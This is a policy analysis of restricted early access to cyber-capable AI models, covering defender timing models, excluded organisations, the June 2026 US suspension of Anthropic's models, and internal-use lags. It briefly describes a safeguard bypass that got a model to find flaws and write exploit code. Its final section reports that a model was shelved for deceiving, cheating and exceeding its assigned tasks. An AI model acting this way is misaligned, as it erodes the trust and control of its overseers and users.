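Here μ (mu) is the rate at which defenders finish, so they take 1/μ years on average, and τ (tau) is the length of the early-access period in years. The table applies the formula to rates that Commey uses.

| Defenders' average time to finish | Attackers' average time to a substitute | Success with 5 months' early access | Success with 12 months' early access |
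|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | About 13 months | 55% | 70% |
| About 5 months | 3 months | 36% | 38% |
| 2 years | About 13 months | 16% | 26% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 9% | 11% |

Longer early access helps much less if attackers can find a substitute quickly. When attackers need only three months on average, extending early access from five months to a year raises the defenders' chance of success by just two percentage points. Speeding up defenders helps far more. With five months of early access and attackers who need about 13 months, cutting the defenders' average time from two years to about five months raises their chance of success from 16% to 55%.

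The slower rows may be more accurate for volunteer-run software, since Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects by November. The faster rows could be more accurate for large companies that run their own software.

Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open-weight release with safeguards did best in 44% of them, early access followed by release in 31%, continued restriction in 18%, and open-weight release with minimal safeguards in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. Continued restriction, for example, did best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones. No policy was best in all conditions, whichever ranges were used.

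The model's assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently fits 2026 badly, because the release of GLM-5.3 gave both sides the same substitute on the same day. After that, the advantage went to whoever could use it first. A gang that already has attack software may need an afternoon, while a hospital has to find staff, get approval and test its systems.

Commey's rates are illustrative assumptions, because the real ones are mostly unknown. To judge whether a particular restriction is worthwhile, a lab or government would need to estimate:

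- how long each kind of attacker and defender would take to find an adequate substitute;
- how much a release would add to what each group can do by a given date;
- how many people a release would newly enable to attack;
- how quickly selected defenders put protection in place, and how much of the exposed software they cover;
- how much misuse the safeguards prevent, and how much legitimate work they obstruct.

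The published lags cover only part of the first item. They are based on when an open-weight model reached a certain score, but attackers could have obtained a comparable model earlier through theft or resale, and many defenders will not use one until much later.

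## Who is left out, and does it matter?

Early access leaves out nearly everyone who has a system to defend. Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after its June expansion, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. Even if the true number is only 200,000, Glasswing reached one in a thousand. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is larger. About 2,000 organisations had signed up by early September, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI pledges US$1bn to protect critical infrastructure with frontier AI capabilities* (2026), though signing up does not guarantee access to the strongest models.

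Anthropic began taking applications for its Mythos models on 6 October, so both numbers have probably grown. But two days later the company said these capabilities had not reached enough of the defenders who need them, according to *Cyber Mission* (2026), a Brazilian news report by Jornal 24 Horas.

### Protection through shared software

A dental practice outside Glasswing still benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, because its laptops install the update. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, criticise both labs' programmes as too narrow but accept that they help all defenders, because so many people use the members' products.

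Anthropic estimates that, for most of the June members, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The estimate supports this argument, but it measures the damage an attack could do, not how many people are now safer. The figures also overlap. If attacks on 100 of the 150 new members could each affect 100 million people, the total would be 10 billion, more than the world's population. The same person therefore depends on several members, and on many other suppliers too.

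Suppose an attacker could use any of 100 weaknesses to get into a hospital, and 60 of them are in products made by early-access members. The members fix half of those, and the hospital installs 80% of the fixes. That removes 24 weaknesses without the hospital having to get a model itself, but the attacker needs only one of the 76 that remain.

Many of the remaining weaknesses are of kinds that no large software maker can repair.

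| Weakness | Hypothetical example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Custom software | A billing program that a water company wrote for itself | Someone who can search and repair that code |
| Misconfigured network | A hospital database that anyone on the internet can open | A test attack on that particular network |
| Old equipment | A pump controller whose maker no longer issues updates | Isolating or replacing the controller |
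| An intruder already inside | A spy using an engineer's stolen password | Monitoring, and staff who can respond |

Governments have a lot of custom software. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that when the US government owns software, it is mainly responsible for finding and patching the flaws, so commercial suppliers' fixes don't reach that software.

Hospitals and utilities also have trouble installing ordinary patches, because their systems must run continuously and an update can interrupt them. They may have to block a connection or watch a machine more closely instead of patching it. A patch also doesn't necessarily remove an intruder who got in earlier, and Anthropic (2026) warns that state-sponsored attackers have spent years gaining footholds in critical systems.

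Even for commercial products, protection depends on which suppliers take part. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state, entered many critical networks through flaws in devices made by Fortinet, Ivanti and Cisco. Of the three, only Cisco was a named launch partner of Glasswing. Fortinet and Ivanti may have joined later, but Anthropic did not name all the new members.

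### Who is missing at home?

Smaller hospitals, utilities and port authorities are the clearest examples of organizations left out of early access. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which often hold sensitive data or run critical systems but have long spent too little on security. Like neglected software, they used to be safe mainly because skilled attackers had better targets. That protection weakens as attacks become cheaper.

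Small banks are in a similar position. The US Treasury urged major banks to test their systems before Mythos became public, and JPMorganChase was among Glasswing's first members. Community banks are much less likely to have the staff to run such tests, even if they had access to a model.

The rules now exclude fewer of these organisations. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that critical infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities, can apply for Defense Access, the broadest tier of Anthropic's programme.

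Defense Access still blocks most of the work that a test attack on a network would require. Anthropic measured this with CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a multi-stage attack. The publicly available model's safeguards blocked the first request every time. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, as many as it did with no safeguards. A hospital with Defense Access could check whether a reported flaw is real, but would struggle to use the model to find out how far an intruder could get through its network. It would need Red Team Access, which requires paperwork that a small team may be unable to supply, or an outside firm that has that access.

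Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access, and only if they have a record of reporting flaws, which leaves out newcomers. Some researchers turned to other firms' code after Glasswing began, and this restriction may also limit how much smaller companies gain from their work.

Open-source maintainers have more options. Since October, any project has been able to request free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models through the OSS Scanner service. Each report includes a demonstration of the flaw and suggested patches (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). The reports arrive faster than Anthropic's earlier ones but may contain mistakes, which volunteers have to catch. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers secure their software.

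### What foreign firms and governments got

Ee and Kraprayoon describe Glasswing's first members as mostly large American firms. The June expansion added organisations in more than 15 countries, which probably still left most countries with none. Hale (2026) reports in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* that BT was the first British company to join publicly. PulseAugur's *Anthropic expands AI vulnerability scanning to critical infrastructure globally* also lists Samsung and NATO, along with other members in Australia, Canada and Japan, but it is an automated summary and so is weak evidence that any particular organisation is a member.

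Choosing members by how many people an attack could affect puts small countries at a disadvantage. An attack on Estonia's tax system could harm all of its about 1.4 million residents, but that is far fewer than the 100 million people Anthropic estimated for most of its June partners. Estonians would benefit if partners repaired Windows or Android, but those partners probably wouldn't repair software that only Estonia uses.

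Some allied governments have obtained access directly from OpenAI. In November, OpenAI described its work with NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which helps protect the alliance's networks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. At the list price for text sent to Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, that would cost at least $2.4 million a month. NATO may pay OpenAI much less, but few hospitals could afford even a small fraction of $2.4 million a month.

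In September, OpenAI offered Ukraine access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. It said it would give Ukrainian teams tools to find flaws and to develop and test fixes. The need was clear, since Ukraine's national response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy companies and telecommunications. But the offer doesn't show how many Ukrainian systems are now safer.

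NATO and Ukraine both have close ties to Washington. Even Britain, which has its own testing institute, briefly had to wait behind US agencies for new models. A government without a frontier lab or close ties to Washington may have to rely on commercial security products or wait for a good enough open-weight model.

### From access to protection

Giving every hospital access to the models would not close the gap. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that a head start is wasted unless defenders also have skilled staff, money and tools that fit their systems. They compare restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which bought time but did not vaccinate anyone. They propose a government-backed effort with three tasks.

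The government would first choose whom to help. It could favour reach, by equipping cloud companies and security providers that already serve many customers, or consequences, by starting with energy, water, transport and communications. A water plant that serves 50,000 people has little reach, but an attack could leave all of them without safe water. Ee and Kraprayoon would also consider how long repairs take, since a well-protected power grid might recover in hours and a damaged water plant in days.

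The next task is to **build usable tools**. A water company's engineers can't let an unfamiliar AI system experiment on working pumps. National laboratories could build a digital twin, a software copy of the control system, where developers and operators would test a tool before connecting it to real equipment. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million through its UPGRADE programme on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems, and one of the programme's teams is building digital twins of hospitals.

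Finally, someone has to **deliver the tools**. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work alongside operators, because small utilities can't compete with banks for people who know both AI and security. They also propose a national service scheme to train such engineers and steer them towards organisations that can't afford to hire them.

This argument fits what happened in open-source software, where volunteers received reports much faster than they could write patches. But some neglected organisations may not need a frontier model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a utility might protect more of its network with a cheaper one. Basic security work would have been enough to fix many of the weaknesses behind the autumn attacks. Anthropic accepts, in a statement Johnson quotes, that critical infrastructure is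 "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

Both labs have started to offer practical help as well as access. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, announced on 8 October, sends engineers to operators of power, water and transport systems, starting with a small group. By then, Anthropic had offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states. OpenAI is running a pilot for public bodies and water systems with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public organisations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the pilot includes training and hands-on help with checking and fixing flaws, but that OpenAI has not said how many defenders are in the first group.

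The $1 billion in that headline would be worth $5,000 to each of 200,000 organisations if split evenly. At $100 to $250 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for checking Firefox flaws, $5,000 buys 20 to 50 hours of a security engineer's time. That could be enough to fix some obvious flaws, but not to monitor for intruders or replace old equipment. OpenAI will have to concentrate the money on far fewer organisations or spend much of it on help that many can share.

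### What came of section 2(c)?

Section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 had already required CISA to issue directives and guidance by 2 July to help some of the same organisations get security tools and to expand government services that use AI for defence.

CISA's June directive on patching binds only federal agencies, and there is little public evidence that the order has brought a frontier model to a rural hospital or a community bank. Guidance doesn't provide a hospital with a model or the staff to use it. The order also depends on money Congress has already provided. The White House told budget officials to look for existing grants, but these were for applicants developing AI that finds security flaws, which few rural hospitals do.

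In September, OpenAI said it would approve every verified US government entity for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price, with training. A city-owned utility might qualify, but a private hospital or community bank would have to apply another way.

### Competition and leaks

Several of Glasswing's launch partners, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft, Google and Cisco, sell security products. Early access lets them improve those products and learn how the new model attacks before their competitors can. A start-up with an equally good product might fall behind within months because it lacks access.

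Hayes, Jolson and colleagues observe in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a delay doesn't change who is ahead if it affects every company equally. The problem arises when a competitor gets "trusted partner" status while others have to wait. They therefore advise companies to seek a place in an early-access programme.

The lab also gains from giving early access. *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, an article in the trade publication ERP Today, calls Glasswing Anthropic's most concrete "enterprise moat" because it ties important institutions to the company's models and tools. This is a commentator's judgement, but a bank that has rebuilt its security checks around one model would find it hard to switch to another.

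If the advantage lets a few vendors take over the market, their customers become less safe in another way. A faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 disrupted airports around the world. Ee and Kraprayoon also warn that security products often have broad access to a network, so a flaw in one gives an attacker a good way in.

There is still a good reason to keep the group small. Each new member brings more logins to steal and more contractors to check. If each organisation has the same independent chance p of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak among n organisations is:

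1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Assuming, for illustration, that each organisation has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% for 50 organisations, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. The number of people with access matters more than the number of organisations, since a large software company could give access to more employees than dozens of small utilities put together. A leak is less harmful when the model stays on the lab's servers, because the lab can cut off a stolen login once it notices.

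Security products that run a restricted model in the background reduce this conflict between reach and secrecy. Vendors in OpenAI's network announced more than 35 such products and services in September. But most were for tools that larger organisations already use, and Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that vendors will build much for small, scattered customers without public money. The approach also makes the choice of vendors more important. A lab could admit competing vendors on the same date and under the same published conditions, which would limit the unfair advantage without issuing many more logins.

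## Who can refuse or withdraw access?

A lab can refuse or withdraw access to a restricted model for almost any reason, and the US government can force it to do so. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for every customer, including vetted defenders.

### What a lab decides alone

A lab decides which model to share, with whom, when, at what price and with which safeguards, and it decides when to stop. In early August OpenAI delayed the release of Astra, its next general model, after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities, and defenders who needed Astra had nobody to appeal to. Days later, Axios reported, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of a model the public already had.

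A high price can exclude a small organisation as effectively as a refusal. The $1 billion pledge in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) makes the company's models affordable for some utilities and hospitals, but only for as long as OpenAI chooses to pay.

Members of Trusted Access for Cyber must still follow OpenAI's usage policies and terms, so OpenAI both sets the rules and judges whether a member has broken them.

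Few laws limit a lab's power to refuse or withdraw access. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 leaves access voluntary, and competition law generally lets a company choose its customers unless it refuses one to protect a monopoly. Britain has no AI law that would force a lab to give UK AISI a model.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. It can also tell the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. But these powers belong to the regulator and don't give, for example, a French hospital the right to use a restricted model. They also apply to models on the EU market, so a lab may be able to avoid them by not offering a model there.

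A contract could protect a defender better than any of these laws, for example by guaranteeing access for a year. The largest partners may have negotiated such terms privately. OpenAI's public terms do not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, even for paying customers.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent it a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department told the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

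Congress had already given the department power over exports, so it did not need a new law for this. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. It is less clear whether they cover a model that stays on the company's own servers, and the controls lasted only 18 days, probably too short for a court to settle the question.

The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time.

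One of the four security staff at the hypothetical appointment-book company might be a Canadian on a work visa. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the other three could have kept using Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. The checks would protect American defenders from another order of this kind, but they would also make such an order easier to issue, because only foreigners would lose access.

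| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | About 100 US organisations |
| From 1 July | Anyone | A set of US organisations, with others to follow |

### Was the bypass serious?

The Commerce Department's letter did not detail its security concern. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. More broadly, the administration worried that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse the most advanced models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan,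 2026).

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit code, even Haiku 4.5, a small, older Claude model. The company argued that if a government recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks, it would halt nearly all releases.

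Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It had reason not to invent this, since it was still negotiating with CAISI. Still, officials might reasonably have feared that a minor bypass three days after launch would soon lead to a worse one.

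That fear is a much stronger reason to suspend Fable 5 than to take Mythos 5 away from vetted partners, who already had a version with fewer safeguards and so didn't need a bypass. Officials may have wanted to keep the underlying model from foreigners regardless of its safeguards.

### How access came back

Anthropic and the government then negotiated for two weeks. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials. Chief executive Dario Amodei took a hands-off role, which people familiar with the talks said helped reduce friction. If they are right, restoring access to a security tool depended partly on which executive negotiated.

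The company was also in a poor position for a long fight. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, and its latest valuation was more than $900 billion.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", all of them American, to use Mythos 5 again. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* puts their number at around 100. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier to block the reported technique.

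The government attached conditions when it lifted the controls. Sobhan reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments, so defenders who regained the model had no assurance of keeping it.

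### What defenders lost

Vetted American defenders had Mythos 5 for three days, then lost access for at least two weeks. Some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine, which cites Bloomberg. Those members could therefore still search their code with a restricted model.

The effect on security is hard to detect. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws at major software makers kept rising through June and July. But many of the flaws published in June must have been found before the order, and a two-week interruption would barely show in monthly figures. The known harm is disrupted work. A team that had planned to start a search with Mythos 5 on Monday 15 June had to postpone it or go back to an older model.

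On 26 June, 100 organisations were approved, so about half of Glasswing's roughly 200 members probably waited longer. The share was higher if some of the approved organisations came from outside the programme.

Foreign partners fared worst. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *The Trump Administration Plans to Deny G7 Countries Access to Claude Mythos*, a page on the news aggregator Ground News, lists reports that the administration refused to exempt even its G7 allies and that Britain asked for an exception.

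It is unclear when these partners got Mythos 5 back. The legal bar ended on 30 June, but Anthropic said that day that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to other domestic and international partners, and gave no date. Chatham House wrote on 2 July that the EU would "presumably" regain access. In September Anthropic again limited a new model, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations, so foreign partners still lacked equal access after the export controls ended.

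The order also made it harder for allies to check the problem that had prompted it. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the ban on foreign nationals covered its British staff while Anthropic was repairing the safeguards. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. A European model would free European defenders from that power, though it would be a poor substitute if it were much weaker than Mythos 5.

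The controls kept Fable 5 from defenders, but also from anyone hoping to find a more serious jailbreak. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, therefore went too far when he told Nextgov/FCW that they restricted only organisations that desperately needed to test their systems. The controls did not affect models from elsewhere. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the suspension, and neither the US government nor Z.ai can take back the copies people have downloaded.

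The order also did not stop work inside the lab. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models but not its American employees, so for two weeks some of the lab's staff could use a model that no outside defender had. Chatham House similarly argues that controls imposed around the time of release do not slow the development of stronger models.

### A request instead of an order

The White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 had much the same effect as an order. The Next Web (2026) reports that the administration approved partners for the model's preview one by one. The preview began on 26 June, the day the Commerce Department approved the first users of Mythos 5. OpenAI disliked the process but called the preview the best path to a wider release.

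A defender left off the list may find a government request harder to challenge than an order. Anthropic could publish the date and scope of the directive it received, and a court could have examined the department's authority. OpenAI formally made the decision about GPT-5.6, so an excluded company had no government decision to contest. It would also have struggled to find out whether OpenAI or the White House had turned it down.

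The restriction probably had little effect on security, because it ended within two weeks and defenders could use OpenAI's earlier models throughout. But it added officials to those who could refuse access, and these officials had no published criteria for choosing a security team.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad before June. In March, after contract talks over the company's limits on military use broke down, the Defense Department declared it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the department believes could endanger national security. Chatham House reports that no American company had received the label before.

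Anthropic challenged the designation in court, arguing that it was retaliation. Nextgov/FCW reports that in March a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction temporarily blocking parts of the designation and an order to end all government use of the company's products. The government appealed, and the case was still going on in June.

In this dispute, Anthropic and the US government each refused the other something, and public-sector defenders stood to lose either way. If Anthropic had won its limits, military users could not have used its model for everything they wanted. If the government had stopped buying from Anthropic, its security teams would have lost one of the best tools for finding flaws. The rift was not complete, since the NSA kept using Mythos during the dispute.

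On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. According to Chatham House, some policy experts see it as a response to the dispute. The directive gives labs a commercial reason to drop such limits. If a supplier objects to a military use unrelated to an agency's work, that agency could also lose a model that works well.

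There is no direct evidence that the dispute caused the export controls a week later, and the government also restricted OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI was treated more gently, with a request before launch instead of an order after it, but that could be because GPT-5.6 was not yet public and Fable 5 was. Good relations may soften a restriction, but they did not prevent one in OpenAI's case.

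### Friends and critics

A lab that chooses its own testers and partners can reward companies that help it and leave out people who embarrass it. It might admit a bank that is about to sign a large contract, or turn down a researcher who published an unflattering result about its last model. The motive would be hard to prove in either case, because the lab can always cite security or limited capacity.

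Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all launch partners in Glasswing, have invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. They also make software and run data centres on which much of the world depends, so a neutral body would probably have chosen them too. We can't tell from the list of partners whether their investments or the world's dependence on them mattered more in their selection.

The June bypass is evidence that even a close partner can cause trouble for a lab. Amazon's cloud business belonged to Glasswing, and a report by Amazon's researchers led to the loss of Anthropic's flagship product for more than two weeks. Anthropic doesn't appear to have punished Amazon, since the two were drafting a common way to judge jailbreaks by the end of the month. But Amazon is very hard to drop because it is an investor and a major supplier of computing power. An independent researcher who found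 the same bypass would have much less protection.

Confidentiality terms can also discourage criticism. Virtual Uncle's newsletter article *Anthropic Just Loosened the Mythos NDA. The Asymmetry Got Worse, Not Better* reports that on 18 May Anthropic began letting Glasswing partners share their findings with regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, subject to responsible disclosure. If this is right, partners were less free to speak during the programme's first six weeks.

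There is still no well-documented public case of a lab removing an early-access partner for criticism. The nearest case involves employees. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety.

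One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which evaluates AI models from outside the labs. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and the public cannot see the messages. Whoever is right, outside testers depend on staff to explain how a model works and where it fails, and staff may say less if they think they could be fired for it.

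Labs have good reasons to want discretion over access. If a criminal steals a login, the lab has to cut it off in minutes, and a hearing beforehand would give the thief more time. Anthropic's defences rely on being able to act this quickly, since it expects some jailbreaks to succeed and uses monitoring to find and stop them. A lab that admits a fraudulent security firm could face lawsuits. Since June, Anthropic has also worried that failing to keep its promises could bring back the export controls. A slow and fully documented selection process would use up much of a head start that lasts only a few months.

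These reasons justify a lab in suspending a defender's account at once, but it should still explain the decision afterwards. It could give its reasons within a few days and let someone outside the lab hear an appeal. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested a neutral board for choosing outside auditors, and a similar board could hear appeals from security teams.

### Would the proposed reforms have helped in June?

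Anthropic made four commitments to the US government on 30 June.

1. It will give designated agencies more early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them. Its technical staff will work alongside the testers.
2. It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the repairs.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
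4. It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

The first commitment might have made little difference in June, because the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The second could have mattered more. If Anthropic had learned of Amazon's report in time, Anthropic and the government could have reviewed it together before 12 June and compared Fable 5 with weaker models before anyone lost access.

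Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first two, but Anthropic hasn't published enough to score the others. An agreed scale might have given officials a reason to wait, but only if they trusted the scorers, which the proposal doesn't require them to do.

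The company makes all four commitments to the government. None guarantees that a hospital or a software maker will keep its access or get a warning before losing it.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, proposes that governments require AI developers, the services that run their models, companies that build on those models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for stronger public bodies to test models before release and support independent assessments.

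The government already had capable testers in June. CAISI judged the safeguards strong, and Anthropic's account doesn't show whether anyone asked for CAISI's opinion before sending the letter. With more staff and equipment, public testers could have examined the Amazon report quickly and told the Commerce Department how serious it was, but this would have helped only if the department had been required to consult them first.

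A law could impose that duty. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a law, officials would have had to put their evidence in writing and let the company respond. They might then have suspended only Fable 5 and left Mythos 5 with vetted partners. The EU's AI Act has a milder version, which allows for a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission asks it to withdraw a model.

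A statute would also carry risks for defenders. Unlike section 3 of the executive order, it would give the government a clear power to block releases, and a future administration might use that power often. A formal review could also take longer than the 18 days the controls lasted. A good law would therefore need an emergency power that expires quickly unless testers confirm the danger, and an exemption for vetted defenders when only the public version is dangerous.

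Allied defenders would need their own exemption. Chatham House reports that there were attempts at the G7 to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models. If one had existed in June, the EU and Britain might have kept their access. Chatham House warns that such a scheme would also increase fears of a divide between countries inside and outside it.

Contracts with notice periods would best protect defenders from the labs themselves. A lab could promise 90 days' warning before it retires a restricted model, raises the price or removes a partner for commercial reasons, while keeping the right to suspend an account immediately for misuse. Such a promise would have been useless against the government's order in June, because a contract can't release a company from its legal duty to obey.

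A lab could guarantee in its contract that, if it has to withdraw one model, the customer keeps the previous one for as long as the law allows. Some Glasswing members had this fallback in practice, because they kept Mythos Preview. A written guarantee would have let the other members plan on it too, though it would fail if the next order covered both models.

Defenders can also rely less on any one lab by getting access to models from several. A team with approved access to OpenAI's models could have kept working on 13 June while Anthropic's newest models were off. Using both labs costs money, since the team has to pass two sets of checks and build its tools to work with both. It would also offer little protection if the government restricted several labs' models at once, as it did on 26 June with the newest models from both companies.

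## Does early access reach the models that labs keep to themselves?

Governments and defenders with early access usually get a lab's internal models late, and they never get some of them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage in a breach at Hugging Face, and no outside defender was due to receive it. Giving defenders a head start over criminals doesn't solve this problem, because the lab is still ahead of everyone else.

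### How long does a lab use a model first?

A lab normally gives outsiders early access to a model once it plans a release, by which time it is already using the model internally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives one of the few public dates for the start of internal use, 24 February. Anthropic was worried enough about this model to conduct a 24-hour internal review first, something it had never done before, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

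OpenAI's announcements do not say when early access to GPT-6 Astra began. OpenAI was testing a model from the same family internally in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by 1 September a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and some companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, had full use of Astra's cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and planned to give paying customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

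| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 24 February | Unknown; a related model was in tests in July |
| First government access | Unknown, but before 7 April | Unknown, but by 1 September |
| First use by partners | March, for launch partners | Unknown, but by 1 September |
| Announced release to vetted users | 7 April | 3 September |
| Public release | None | In the days after 3 September |

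A partner that got Mythos Preview on 7 April was six weeks behind Anthropic's staff, and one that started in March was up to five weeks behind. The staff began with an early version, so their model was slightly different for part of that time.

A delay of six weeks matters more when new models arrive quickly. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to some partners on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Suppose its staff had also used Mythos 5 for six weeks by then. They would have moved on to it at the end of April, and a partner that started on 7 April would have been level with the lab for only three of the nine weeks. If a lab shares a new model every T weeks and uses each one internally for L weeks first, its partners have its best model for this share of the time:

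(T − L) / T

If a lab uses each new model internally for six weeks before giving outsiders access, outsiders have its newest model a third of the time when a new one comes every nine weeks, and never when one comes every six. By this measure, faster releases don't help outsiders unless the lab also shortens the period of internal use.

### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra within weeks. It planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September, 25 days after Daybreak members got GPT-6 Astra, the company confirmed that it would not release the new model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

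The model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond its assigned task.

There is no public evidence that government testers or vetted defenders had GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI shelved it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral", but that doesn't rule out outside testing. OpenAI had shown GPT-6 Astra to the US and British governments before its public release, and an October launch could have put GPT-6.1 Astra within the US government's 30-day window in September.

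OpenAI cancelled the launch but still has the model, and it plans to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but objects that the public has to trust the company to fix the failings and keep the model contained in the meantime. Outsiders have a particular reason to examine a model that its developer considers too unsafe to sell, but cancelling the release removes the usual occasion for showing it to them.

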